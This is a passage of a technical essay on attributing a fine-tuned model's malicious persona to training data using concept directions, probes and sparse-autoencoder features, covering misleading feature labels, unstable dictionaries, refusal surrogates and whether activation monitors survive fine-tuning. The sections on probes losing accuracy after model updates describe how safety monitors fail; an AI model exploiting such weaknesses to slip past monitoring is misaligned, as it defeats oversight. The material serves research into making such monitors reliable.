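For attribution, poor steering suggests that the reading may be wrong but doesn't prove it. A direction that reads a concept accurately often has to subtract whatever else affects the activation. The encoder direction $(1, -0.75)$ in the earlier example gave the correct reading for its feature because it cancelled the overlap with another feature. Adding it to an activation would raise the first entry as intended but also lower the second, which might spoil the output. Training moves activations by $r(z)$ rather than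 $v$. Attribution therefore depends on whether the movements that raise the reading also make the model's answers more malicious, and a steering experiment tests only one such movement.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that better statistics on activations can't, in general, settle this without an experiment. Suppose that every observed activation has 0 as its second entry, and that the model's output equals the first entry. The data would look the same if the output were the first entry plus or minus five times the second. Raising the second entry by 1 would change the output by 0, 5 or −5 in the three cases. Correlations, differences of means and probe weights are the same in all three, so they can't determine the size of the effect or even its sign.

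The proof holds only if the steering push goes outside the range of variation in the observed activations, which is common when there are few prompts and many dimensions. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven similar prompts, and nearly all of a typical steering push lay outside that range.

They also compared two kinds of prediction with real interventions in models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. One came from a probe that relates a feature's reading to the probability of the correct answer, and the other from the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which takes one backward pass per prompt. When switching off a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, and the probe in only 17–35%. The probe may have done worse than chance partly because it reads only the last token, and so predicts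 no change for a feature that is active only on earlier ones.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

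Concept Influence uses gradients to link the training data to the reading. The link from the reading to the model's behaviour depends on how the investigator chose $v$, and if that choice used only labelled activations, the result of Guo and colleagues applies to it. The investigator can partly check this link by computing $g_{\text{out}}$, the gradient of the revenge reply's log-probability with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. The product $v \cdot g_{\text{out}}$ estimates how a small push along $v$ would change the probability of that reply. If it is close to zero, a ranking based on $v$ may explain a representation that does not affect the reply.

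### Features with one label and two meanings

A dictionary feature's label usually describes the texts that activate the feature. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, also examined how each feature affects the output. They built a language-model agent that searches for the words that activate a feature, then strengthens the feature and records which next words become more likely. For 215 features of Gemma-2-2B, both the input description and the output description passed the agent's tests. In 70.7% of these, the two descriptions differed in meaning.

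| Relation | Share | Activated by | Makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The headline figure overstates the problem. A language model predicts what comes next, so a feature that responds to trucks can reasonably promote "freight" instead of "truck". Liu and colleagues assigned the categories with help from a language model, and distinguishing "same" from "related" takes judgment. Only about one feature in fourteen had effects with no established connection to its inputs.

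A related meaning can still mislead an investigator. One feature responds to the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Similarly, a feature that responds to descriptions of cruelty might promote words of condemnation. An investigator who labelled it "malice" and deleted the training examples that strengthened it could remove the data that taught the model to condemn cruelty. The attribution would be correct for the feature, but because of the label, the investigator would expect the opposite effect on behaviour.

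Knowing both ends helps when choosing features to steer with. Liu and colleagues applied their descriptions to AxBench and kept the features that looked likely to work. This improved the steering score, averaged over different numbers of kept features, by 23%. The score was still low, since it started at only 0.140 out of 2.

Some features have no fixed output meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next words. The changes rarely pointed in one direction. They often fell within a few directions for features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, but were mostly scattered for features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

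Scattered effects can still be large. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to sets of words, so that "smell" and "produce" together meant "find". On prompts the model had answered correctly, removing nine features lowered accuracy to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The first nine features evidently help the model look up whichever label the prompt defines, so the word they promote changes with the prompt.

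A ranking for a feature that performs an operation can identify data that strengthen the operation, but it doesn't predict what the model will output. For induction heads, Chen and colleagues addressed this by varying the direction in their measurement function with the token to be copied. Measuring a malicious persona may also require a direction that varies with context if the persona leads to threats in one conversation and flattery in another.

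### Mixed features and unstable dictionaries

A single feature can also respond to two unrelated kinds of text. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which studies refusal in a small Llama model, feature 1636 is active both on requests for conspiracy stories, such as claims that the moon landing was a hoax, and on requests to extract the subject line from a corporate e-mail. The paper's simplified model of refusal gives each feature one weight, and the weight for feature 1636 predicts compliance, mainly because of the harmless e-mail tasks. Someone who saw only the conspiracy requests might conclude that the Llama model tends to comply with them.

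Influence scores have the same problem. When the feature is active, the gradient of its reading points along $w_{\text{enc}}$ regardless of which of the two meanings activated it, so training examples of both kinds can get credit. Using only conspiracy requests as query inputs helps to the extent that the model processes them with different parameters than it uses for the e-mail tasks.

Adding up scores by topic can make the mixture worse. Suppose ten conspiracy stories each raise the reading by 0.5, and a thousand e-mail tasks each raise it by 0.01. The conspiracy stories take the top ten places in the ranking, but the e-mail tasks have twice as much influence in total. An investigator who had labelled the feature "conspiracy" would wrongly conclude that the model learned about conspiracies mostly from e-mail tasks.

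A different sparse autoencoder might have separated the two meanings. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

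The language model was the same each time, so these differences can't come from its training data. An investigator could look for malice in two equally good dictionaries, find a different feature in each, and get two different rankings of the same survey answers.

Even shared features may not be close enough. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, so each has a component of 0.7 along the other and a slightly larger component, about 0.71, perpendicular to it. That is a larger error than in the example with 0.8 and 0.6. Most shared pairs are probably much closer, because the similarities formed a high cluster and a low one.

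An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. Overlap between dictionaries rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. An older autoencoder design that penalises the total activation of the features was also more stable than one that keeps a fixed number of them active. A malice feature that reappears in several dictionaries is therefore a safer target than one that appears only once, although all of the dictionaries could still mix malice with the same other concept.

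### Output targets have a direction too

These problems count less heavily against internal targets because output targets don't measure the concept any better. When Kowal and colleagues used the log-probability of the revenge reply, they found groups about tax relief and food, which shows that it doesn't measure malice either.

An output target can be compared with a concept target because it also has a direction. For the parameters up to layer $\ell$, the gradient of the reply's log-probability is $J_q^{\top} g_{\text{out}}$, which is the Concept Influence gradient with $g_{\text{out}}$ in place of $v$. The reply's wording determines $g_{\text{out}}$, a direction that nobody has named. In the small model from earlier, it was $(0.2, 1)$, and its cosine with the malice direction $(1, 0)$ is only about 0.2. A flawed probe with a cosine of 0.8 would be a much better measure of malice.

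$g_{\text{out}}$ describes changes that affect the output, while a direction $v$ computed from labelled activations may not. The errors in $g_{\text{out}}$ also differ between replies, so averaging over many varied replies can cancel some of them, whereas the error in $v$ is the same for every query.

Shorter output targets also have problems. The refusal study measures refusal by the log-probability of "I can't". The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts, but the cutoff that best separated refusals from compliance was a predicted log-probability of about −28, or a probability of less than one in a trillion. Perhaps the model usually words its refusals differently.

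People can check $v$ before using it by running any text through the model and seeing whether the reading makes sense. Kim and colleagues did a similar check with images and found that pictures of pinstripes scored highly for "CEO". But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers scrutinise directions that an algorithm found by itself and rarely question those trained from labelled examples, since the label seems to establish what they mean. Looking at the highest-scoring texts also may not reveal a wrong reading. If the most malicious texts are also the most melodramatic, the top of the list looks right for both $v$ and $v^*$.

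### Checking a reading before trusting the ranking

The most direct check uses texts in which the concept appears without the traits likely to accompany it, and texts in which those traits appear without the concept. With the numbers above, a calm malicious answer should score 4 units higher than a calm harmless one, and a melodramatic harmless answer should score no higher than the calm harmless one. The flawed direction gives differences of 3.2 and 1.8 instead. The 1.8 shows that the direction also responds to melodrama. A test set of only melodramatic malicious answers and calm harmless ones would not reveal this, because malice and melodrama always occur together in it.

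*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies a similar test to many concepts at once. It runs each probe on the labels of every other concept, where a probe that has learned only its own concept should do no better than chance. Probes on the middle layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B passed, with nearly perfect accuracy on their own concepts and chance accuracy on the others. The test can only show that a probe has picked up another concept if someone has labeled that concept, so someone studying malice would need labels for melodrama, anger, crime and anything else the probe seems likely to have picked up.

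Once the investigator suspects another concept, such as melodrama, they can train a direction for it and rank the training data by that direction too. This takes little extra compute, because each training gradient can be compared with any number of directions while it is in memory. If nearly the same examples top the malice and melodrama rankings, the investigator can't safely attribute the model's malice to those examples. Subtracting the melodrama component from $v$ leaves $0.8v^*$, which ranks the data exactly as $v^*$ does. But in a real model the two concepts may overlap, and then the subtraction also removes some of the malice. It is safer to compute both rankings and look at the examples whose position changes most.

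A training example that ranks near the top for many random directions probably moves activations a lot in general, for instance because it is long. But random directions are a weak control, since most of them correspond to nothing the model represents. Probes trained on the same activations with shuffled labels are a somewhat stronger one. For dictionary features, Hoang and colleagues used a stricter control: random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the ones under study.

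Training several probes helps only if their mistakes differ. Ten probes trained on the same examples of theatrical villains will all learn the melodramatic style, and their agreement will look like confirmation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* acknowledges that a probe can learn style instead of the concept if the two are correlated in its labels. The labelled texts should therefore come from different sources, such as transcripts of real threats, fraudulent e-mails and a model's own answers.

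Suppose four such probes each have the form $0.8v^* + 0.6u_i$, with perpendicular errors $u_i$. Their average is $0.8v^*$ plus 0.15 times each error, and its cosine with $v^*$ is about 0.94. The blackmail advice still scores 0.8, while a text that pushes 1.5 along one of the errors now scores only 0.225. The separate rankings are useful too, because an example that ranks highly in just one of them probably ranks there because of that probe's error.

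Steering tests whether the direction affects behaviour, but it can't rule out that the direction also contains a second concept, such as melodrama. Adding $0.8v^* + 0.6u$ to the activations should still make the answers more malicious, because the larger component is along $v^*$. The judge should therefore score the answers for melodrama as well as malice. The investigator should also subtract the direction from the misaligned model's activations, because that is closer to what deleting the responsible data should achieve.

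Persona vectors use a judge's scores to decide which answers define the direction $v$, so a judge that scores melodrama as malice builds that error into $v$. People or a different model should therefore judge the final behaviour, using written instructions that don't mention the direction.

Deleting the disputed training examples is a more specific test than deleting the top of the ranking. The investigator can retrain the model without the examples that rank highly with $v$ but fall far down the list after the subtraction, and separately retrain it without an equal number that rank highly both before and after. If only the second deletion makes the model less malicious, the first group probably ranked highly because of the melodrama.

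## What is the counterfactual when the concept direction was itself learned from the data?

Kowal and colleagues keep the malice direction fixed, although a model fine-tuned on different survey answers would give a somewhat different one. The counterfactual malice reading can therefore be defined in two ways. Applying the old direction to the new model gives a frozen reading, while fitting the direction again to the new model's activations gives a refitted reading.

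### Two terms in the derivative

Let $v(\theta)$ be the direction that the labelled examples give for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $a(\theta)$ be the query's activation. The refitted reading is $v(\theta) \cdot a(\theta)$, and a small change in the training data changes it by

$$d(v \cdot a) = v \cdot da + a \cdot dv.$$

The first term arises because the activation moves, and the second because the direction moves. Concept Influence keeps only the first. *RefusalGuard* (2026) draws a similar distinction for refusal. Fine-tuning can move the activations of harmful prompts away from the region connected with refusal, or rotate the region itself.

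Suppose a change in the data rotates the whole activation space by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees. If the original direction is $v = (1, 0)$ and the activation is $a = (1, 2)$, the activation moves by about (−0.2, 0.1) and the refitted direction by about (0, 0.1). The first term, from the change in the activation, is about −0.2, and the second, from the change in the direction, is about +0.2. The reading along the frozen direction therefore falls from 1 to about 0.8, while the reading along the refitted direction stays at 1.

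Rotating all the activations together does not change the reading from a difference-of-means direction, provided the direction is refitted afterward. The reading is the query activation's average dot product with the positive examples' activations, minus its average dot product with the negative examples' activations, and rotation preserves dot products. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses the same idea to compare separately trained networks, describing each input by how similar its activation is to those of a shared set of reference inputs.

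Including the second term in an influence score needn't cost much. For a difference of means, the score becomes

$$s_{\text{refit}}(z) = v \cdot r(z) + a \cdot \left[\frac{1}{n_{+}}\sum_{i \in +} r_i(z) - \frac{1}{n_{-}}\sum_{i \in -} r_i(z)\right],$$

where $r(z)$ is again the predicted movement of the query's activation as $z$ gets more weight, and $r_i(z)$ is the predicted movement of labelled example $i$'s activation. The extra work is one backward pass per labelled example, starting from $a$ instead of $v$. A few hundred such passes are enough however large the training set is. It also helps to rescale the refitted direction to length 1. Otherwise, doubling every activation would double both $v$ and $a$ and make the reading four times as large.

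The same approach suits a linear probe, since a second influence calculation can estimate how the probe's weights move. But Paulo and Belrose found that retraining a sparse autoencoder gives different features, so the approach doesn't suit one. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) reports something similar for smaller sets of sparse directions. Across repeated training runs on the same language model, the matched directions had average cosines of only 0.66 to 0.77. Differences of that size could easily hide the effect of a few survey answers, so there is good reason to keep a dictionary fixed.

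### A concept that moves

A larger rotation can make the frozen reading useless. Suppose a model stores malice in the first entry of an activation and a retrained model stores it in the second. The retrained model's later layers have changed to match, so both models give the same output.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Query's activation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Later weights | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
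| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen reading | 1 | 0 |
| Refitted reading | 1 | 1 |

An investigator who looked only at the frozen reading would conclude that the deleted data had taught the model everything it knew about malice. The retrained model might also use the first entry for something else, such as formality, in which case the frozen reading would measure formality under the label "malice".

Separately trained language models seem to differ in roughly this way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a single rotation between two models using 6,000 words, then uses it to transfer steering vectors for 300 other words from one model to the other. A vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely. In the middle layers, the correlation between these side effects for the transferred vectors and for the receiving model's own vectors was 0.78 with the rotation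 and 0.85 with the best linear map.

A pure rotation is unlikely to come from the training data. In the simple model above, rotating the activations and the later weights together leaves every output unchanged, and so every training example's loss. The loss gradient therefore has no component along that rotation. Which entry stores malice depends mainly on the random starting parameters.

This is why a frozen direction suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch. Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with the same representation of malice in the same place, and a small change in the data may not move it far. Models trained from different random starting parameters don't start with a shared representation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tune from a shared checkpoint for a single pass through the data, which keeps them close to the favourable case. But their derivation assumes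 an infinitesimal change in one example's weight, and deleting a large share of the survey answers is a much bigger change.

Fitting the direction to the shared checkpoint, before fine-tuning, would simplify the question further. The survey answers can't affect that direction, so the second term is zero. The investigator then only needs to know whether the direction still measures malice in the fine-tuned models.

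### How far directions persist

Several experiments test this by training a probe on one model and applying it unchanged to a later version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of probe on chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them to the developers' chat versions and to distilled versions that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its reasoning model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) follows models through continued training and compares different random seeds.

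The first two use AUC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one.

| Change to the model | Performance of the unchanged probe |
|---|---|
| Storing the parameters less precisely (Duan) | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in about 2% of cases |
| LoRA fine-tuning (Duan) | AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases |
| Chat training or distillation (Tsatsos) | AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 |
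| 1,500 further training steps (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*) | Near chance |
| A different random seed (*Train the Model, Not the Reader*) | At chance |

Surprisingly, brief LoRA fine-tuning did more damage than distillation on hundreds of thousands of examples, and the choice of concept may explain part of the difference. In Duan's experiments, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for the probe trained on XSTest. XSTest pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos also trained his probes on XSTest, so he may have picked an unusually durable direction.

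Even this direction doesn't always last. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost about 8 to 10 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) after a little fine-tuning on refusals. We can't infer from either result how long a malice direction would last, so anyone who wants to freeze one has to test it on the model they are studying.

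The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for that test. Tsatsos found that the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. In the distilled models, based on the angle alone, the old probe should have kept 82–86% of the separation available to a new one, but it kept 88–98%. Part of the rotation was probably perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the reading. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

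However, AUC is a lenient measure for our purpose because it depends only on the order of the readings. If fine-tuning raised the malice reading of every text by 2, the AUC would stay the same, but Concept Influence would still attribute the revenge reply's increase to training examples. Comparing the reply with harmless texts in the same model would reveal such a general shift.

Duan mostly took readings at the last token of the prompt. In a small additional test on responses, AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for prompts. This matters for Concept Influence, which takes its readings on the model's responses.

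These experiments compare a model before and after further training. Attribution usually compares two models fine-tuned on nearly the same data, so their concept directions may drift in mostly the same way. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) refitted a refusal direction at several points during instruction fine-tuning and found that it drifted steadily in three language models, with the largest shift early on, such as after one pass through the data. Kowal and colleagues' models would be in that early period too. But if fine-tuning with and without the top-ranked survey answers rotates the malice direction in the same way, a direction fitted to one model would still work on the other.

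The evidence for pretraining is mixed. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) finds that steering vectors from early checkpoints are noisy and capture concepts better as training continues. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could still steer a finished OLMo model with persona vectors from its pretraining checkpoints. Steering requires less of a vector than accurate measurement does, because even a very noisy vector can push a model towards malice.

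### What refitting can hide

If the reading along a frozen concept direction falls, refitting the direction can help show whether the concept has weakened or only moved. In Duan's experiments, new probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also describes a failure in which new probes lose accuracy too because the model no longer stores the information.

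Refitting the concept direction also adds noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) resampled the prompts used to compute refusal directions and compared the resulting directions within each model. Their cosines were mostly above 0.9, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in the early and middle layers of fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, as large as some of the rotations Tsatsos measured between models. Using the same labelled texts for both models, as he did, should cancel some of this noise.

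Scaling a refitted direction to length 1 also removes information about how strongly the model separates the two classes. If the mean activations for malicious and harmless answers were once 4 units apart and are now 0.1 apart, their scaled difference still has length 1. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore tracks the refusal direction's length before scaling, its angle to the original, and how much the refusal rate drops when the researchers remove the direction from the activations at each checkpoint. The last measurement shows whether the model still uses the refitted direction.

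An investigator can also keep the old direction and translate the new model's activations into the old coordinates. Duan ran unlabelled texts through both versions of a model to fit such a map, which repaired the probes in all 111 cases that needed repair. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a similar map restored the probes in all nine cases, whereas a rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. Representations evidently stretch and shear as well as rotate, so the rotation example is simpler than what happens in practice.

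Translation can also work between different language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted a linear map on neutral text and used it to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance available in the target model. Steering directions usually lost more of their effect, so a direction that transfers well as a probe may not influence the new model in the same way.

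A flexible map can also erase the effect the investigator wants to measure. Suppose deleting some survey answers lowers the malice reading of the revenge reply from 5 to 1. A map fitted on that reply could send its new activation back to the old one, and the reading would return to 5. The texts used to fit the map should therefore be unrelated to malice, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

### Refitting a model of refusal

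*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* is a partial answer to the problem of the moving direction. It keeps the autoencoder fixed but refits the relation between its features and refusal. The researchers studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose 75 features whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They collected these activations in a matrix $X$, with one row per prompt, and the log-probability of a reply beginning "I can't" in a vector $Y$. A ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then gives the feature weights

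$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A positive weight predicts refusal and a negative one predicts compliance. The fitted regression is a surrogate, a simplified stand-in for how the language model decides whether to refuse.

To score a training pair of a prompt and a response, the researchers take one gradient step on it, run the evaluation prompts again, and measure the changes in the layer's activations and in $Y$. They convert the activation changes into feature changes, $\Delta X$, with a linear approximation of the autoencoder. The surrogate's weights then change by approximately

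$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\left[\Delta X^{\top}(Y - XW) + X^{\top}(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W)\right].$$

The $\Delta X$ terms give the effect of training through changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the $\Delta Y$ term gives the effect through changes in how readily the model refuses them. In an example with one feature, no penalty and a weight of 2, if every activation rises by 10% and refusal doesn't change, the weight falls to 1.82. The formula approximates this as 1.8. So the weight can fall even though the representation has become stronger and the behaviour is the same.

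The researchers scored 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. For a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, both kinds of pair changed the activations about equally. The refusal pairs raised the log-probability of refusing more than the helpful pairs did, so they had more effect on the feature's weight. A frozen reading would have missed that difference because it measures only the change in activations.

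The explanation is only as good as the surrogate, which predicts the language model's decisions poorly. The table compares the surrogate's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Evaluation prompts | Surrogate | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, natural mix of refusals and compliance | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Harmful, equal numbers of refusals and compliance | 63.9% | 50.0% |
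| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |

The result in the last row is particularly weak. The language model refused about 63% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones, so predicting refusal for every harmful prompt and no harmless ones would be right about 81% of the time. Much of what determines refusal must lie outside the 75 features or depend on them nonlinearly. Feature 1636, which has two unrelated meanings, is one example.

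Refitting the weights also doesn't fully solve the rotation problem. Suppose malice moves from the first of two features to the second, and refusal depends on malice as before. The refitted weights go from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, and the surrogate makes the same predictions. But the method summarises a training pair's effect as the dot product of $\Delta W$ and $W$, which is $(-1, 1) \cdot (1, 0) = -1$. A negative score is supposed to mean that the pair worked against the existing policy, but the predictions haven't changed. The linear approximation would miss the second feature if that feature was inactive before the gradient step.

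The sign of this score is also hard to interpret because most of the largest weights are negative. If training raises a weight from −3 to −2.5, the surrogate moves towards refusal, but the weight contributes 0.5 × −3 = −1.5 to the score. The score measures whether the existing weights grow in magnitude, and when a negative weight does, the surrogate moves towards compliance.

The researchers then fine-tuned the language model on different versions of the 200 pairs. One version left out 86 pairs that an automatic rule had flagged by their scores. Another left out 34 refusals after two of the researchers checked whether each pair affected any relevant feature in the right direction. A language model judged the start of each reply to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

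| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without the automatically flagged pairs | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without the pairs that people rejected | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 4.5 percentage points" is an increase from 79.5% to 84.0% in the judged accuracy of generated replies, meaning refusal of harmful prompts and compliance with harmless ones. It is not a gain in the surrogate's accuracy. Most of the gain comes from ten fewer refusals of harmless prompts, and even at 84.0% the model is slightly less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

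Removing 34 refusals and no helpful answers would probably make a model refuse less often, whichever refusals the researchers chose. They acknowledge that they need a matched random control, more than one training run and separate evaluation prompts. The automatic rule gained only half a point, or one prompt in 200. It seems to treat examples with higher scores as pushing the model towards refusal, but the negative weights make that doubtful. The human review may therefore have contributed more to the improvement than the scores did.

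### Choosing between the readings and behaviour

The frozen reading, the refitted reading and the model's behaviour answer different questions about a change in the training data.

| What to measure | Question | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reading | Would the existing direction give a different number? | Small changes to fine-tuning data from a shared checkpoint |
| Refitted reading | Would the new model represent the concept differently? | Large data changes, pretraining and different random seeds |
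| Behaviour | Would the model answer differently? | Deciding which data to remove |

The frozen reading also suits a developer who plans to use the same probe as a monitor through several rounds of fine-tuning. A fall from 1 to 0 is a problem for them even if the model behaves as before, because the monitor has stopped working. An influence score with a fixed direction can help find the data that broke it.

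The same fall would be useless to an investigator who wants a less malicious model if the model's behaviour didn't change. Behaviour can also change before the representation does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift of representations. A model may therefore stop recommending weapons soon after the data change, while its internal representation of malice, and both readings of it, stay almost the same.

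Retraining on the same survey answers in a new random order gives a baseline for all three measurements. If the frozen reading of the revenge reply changes as much between these runs as it does after deleting the top-ranked answers, the deletion doesn't explain the change.
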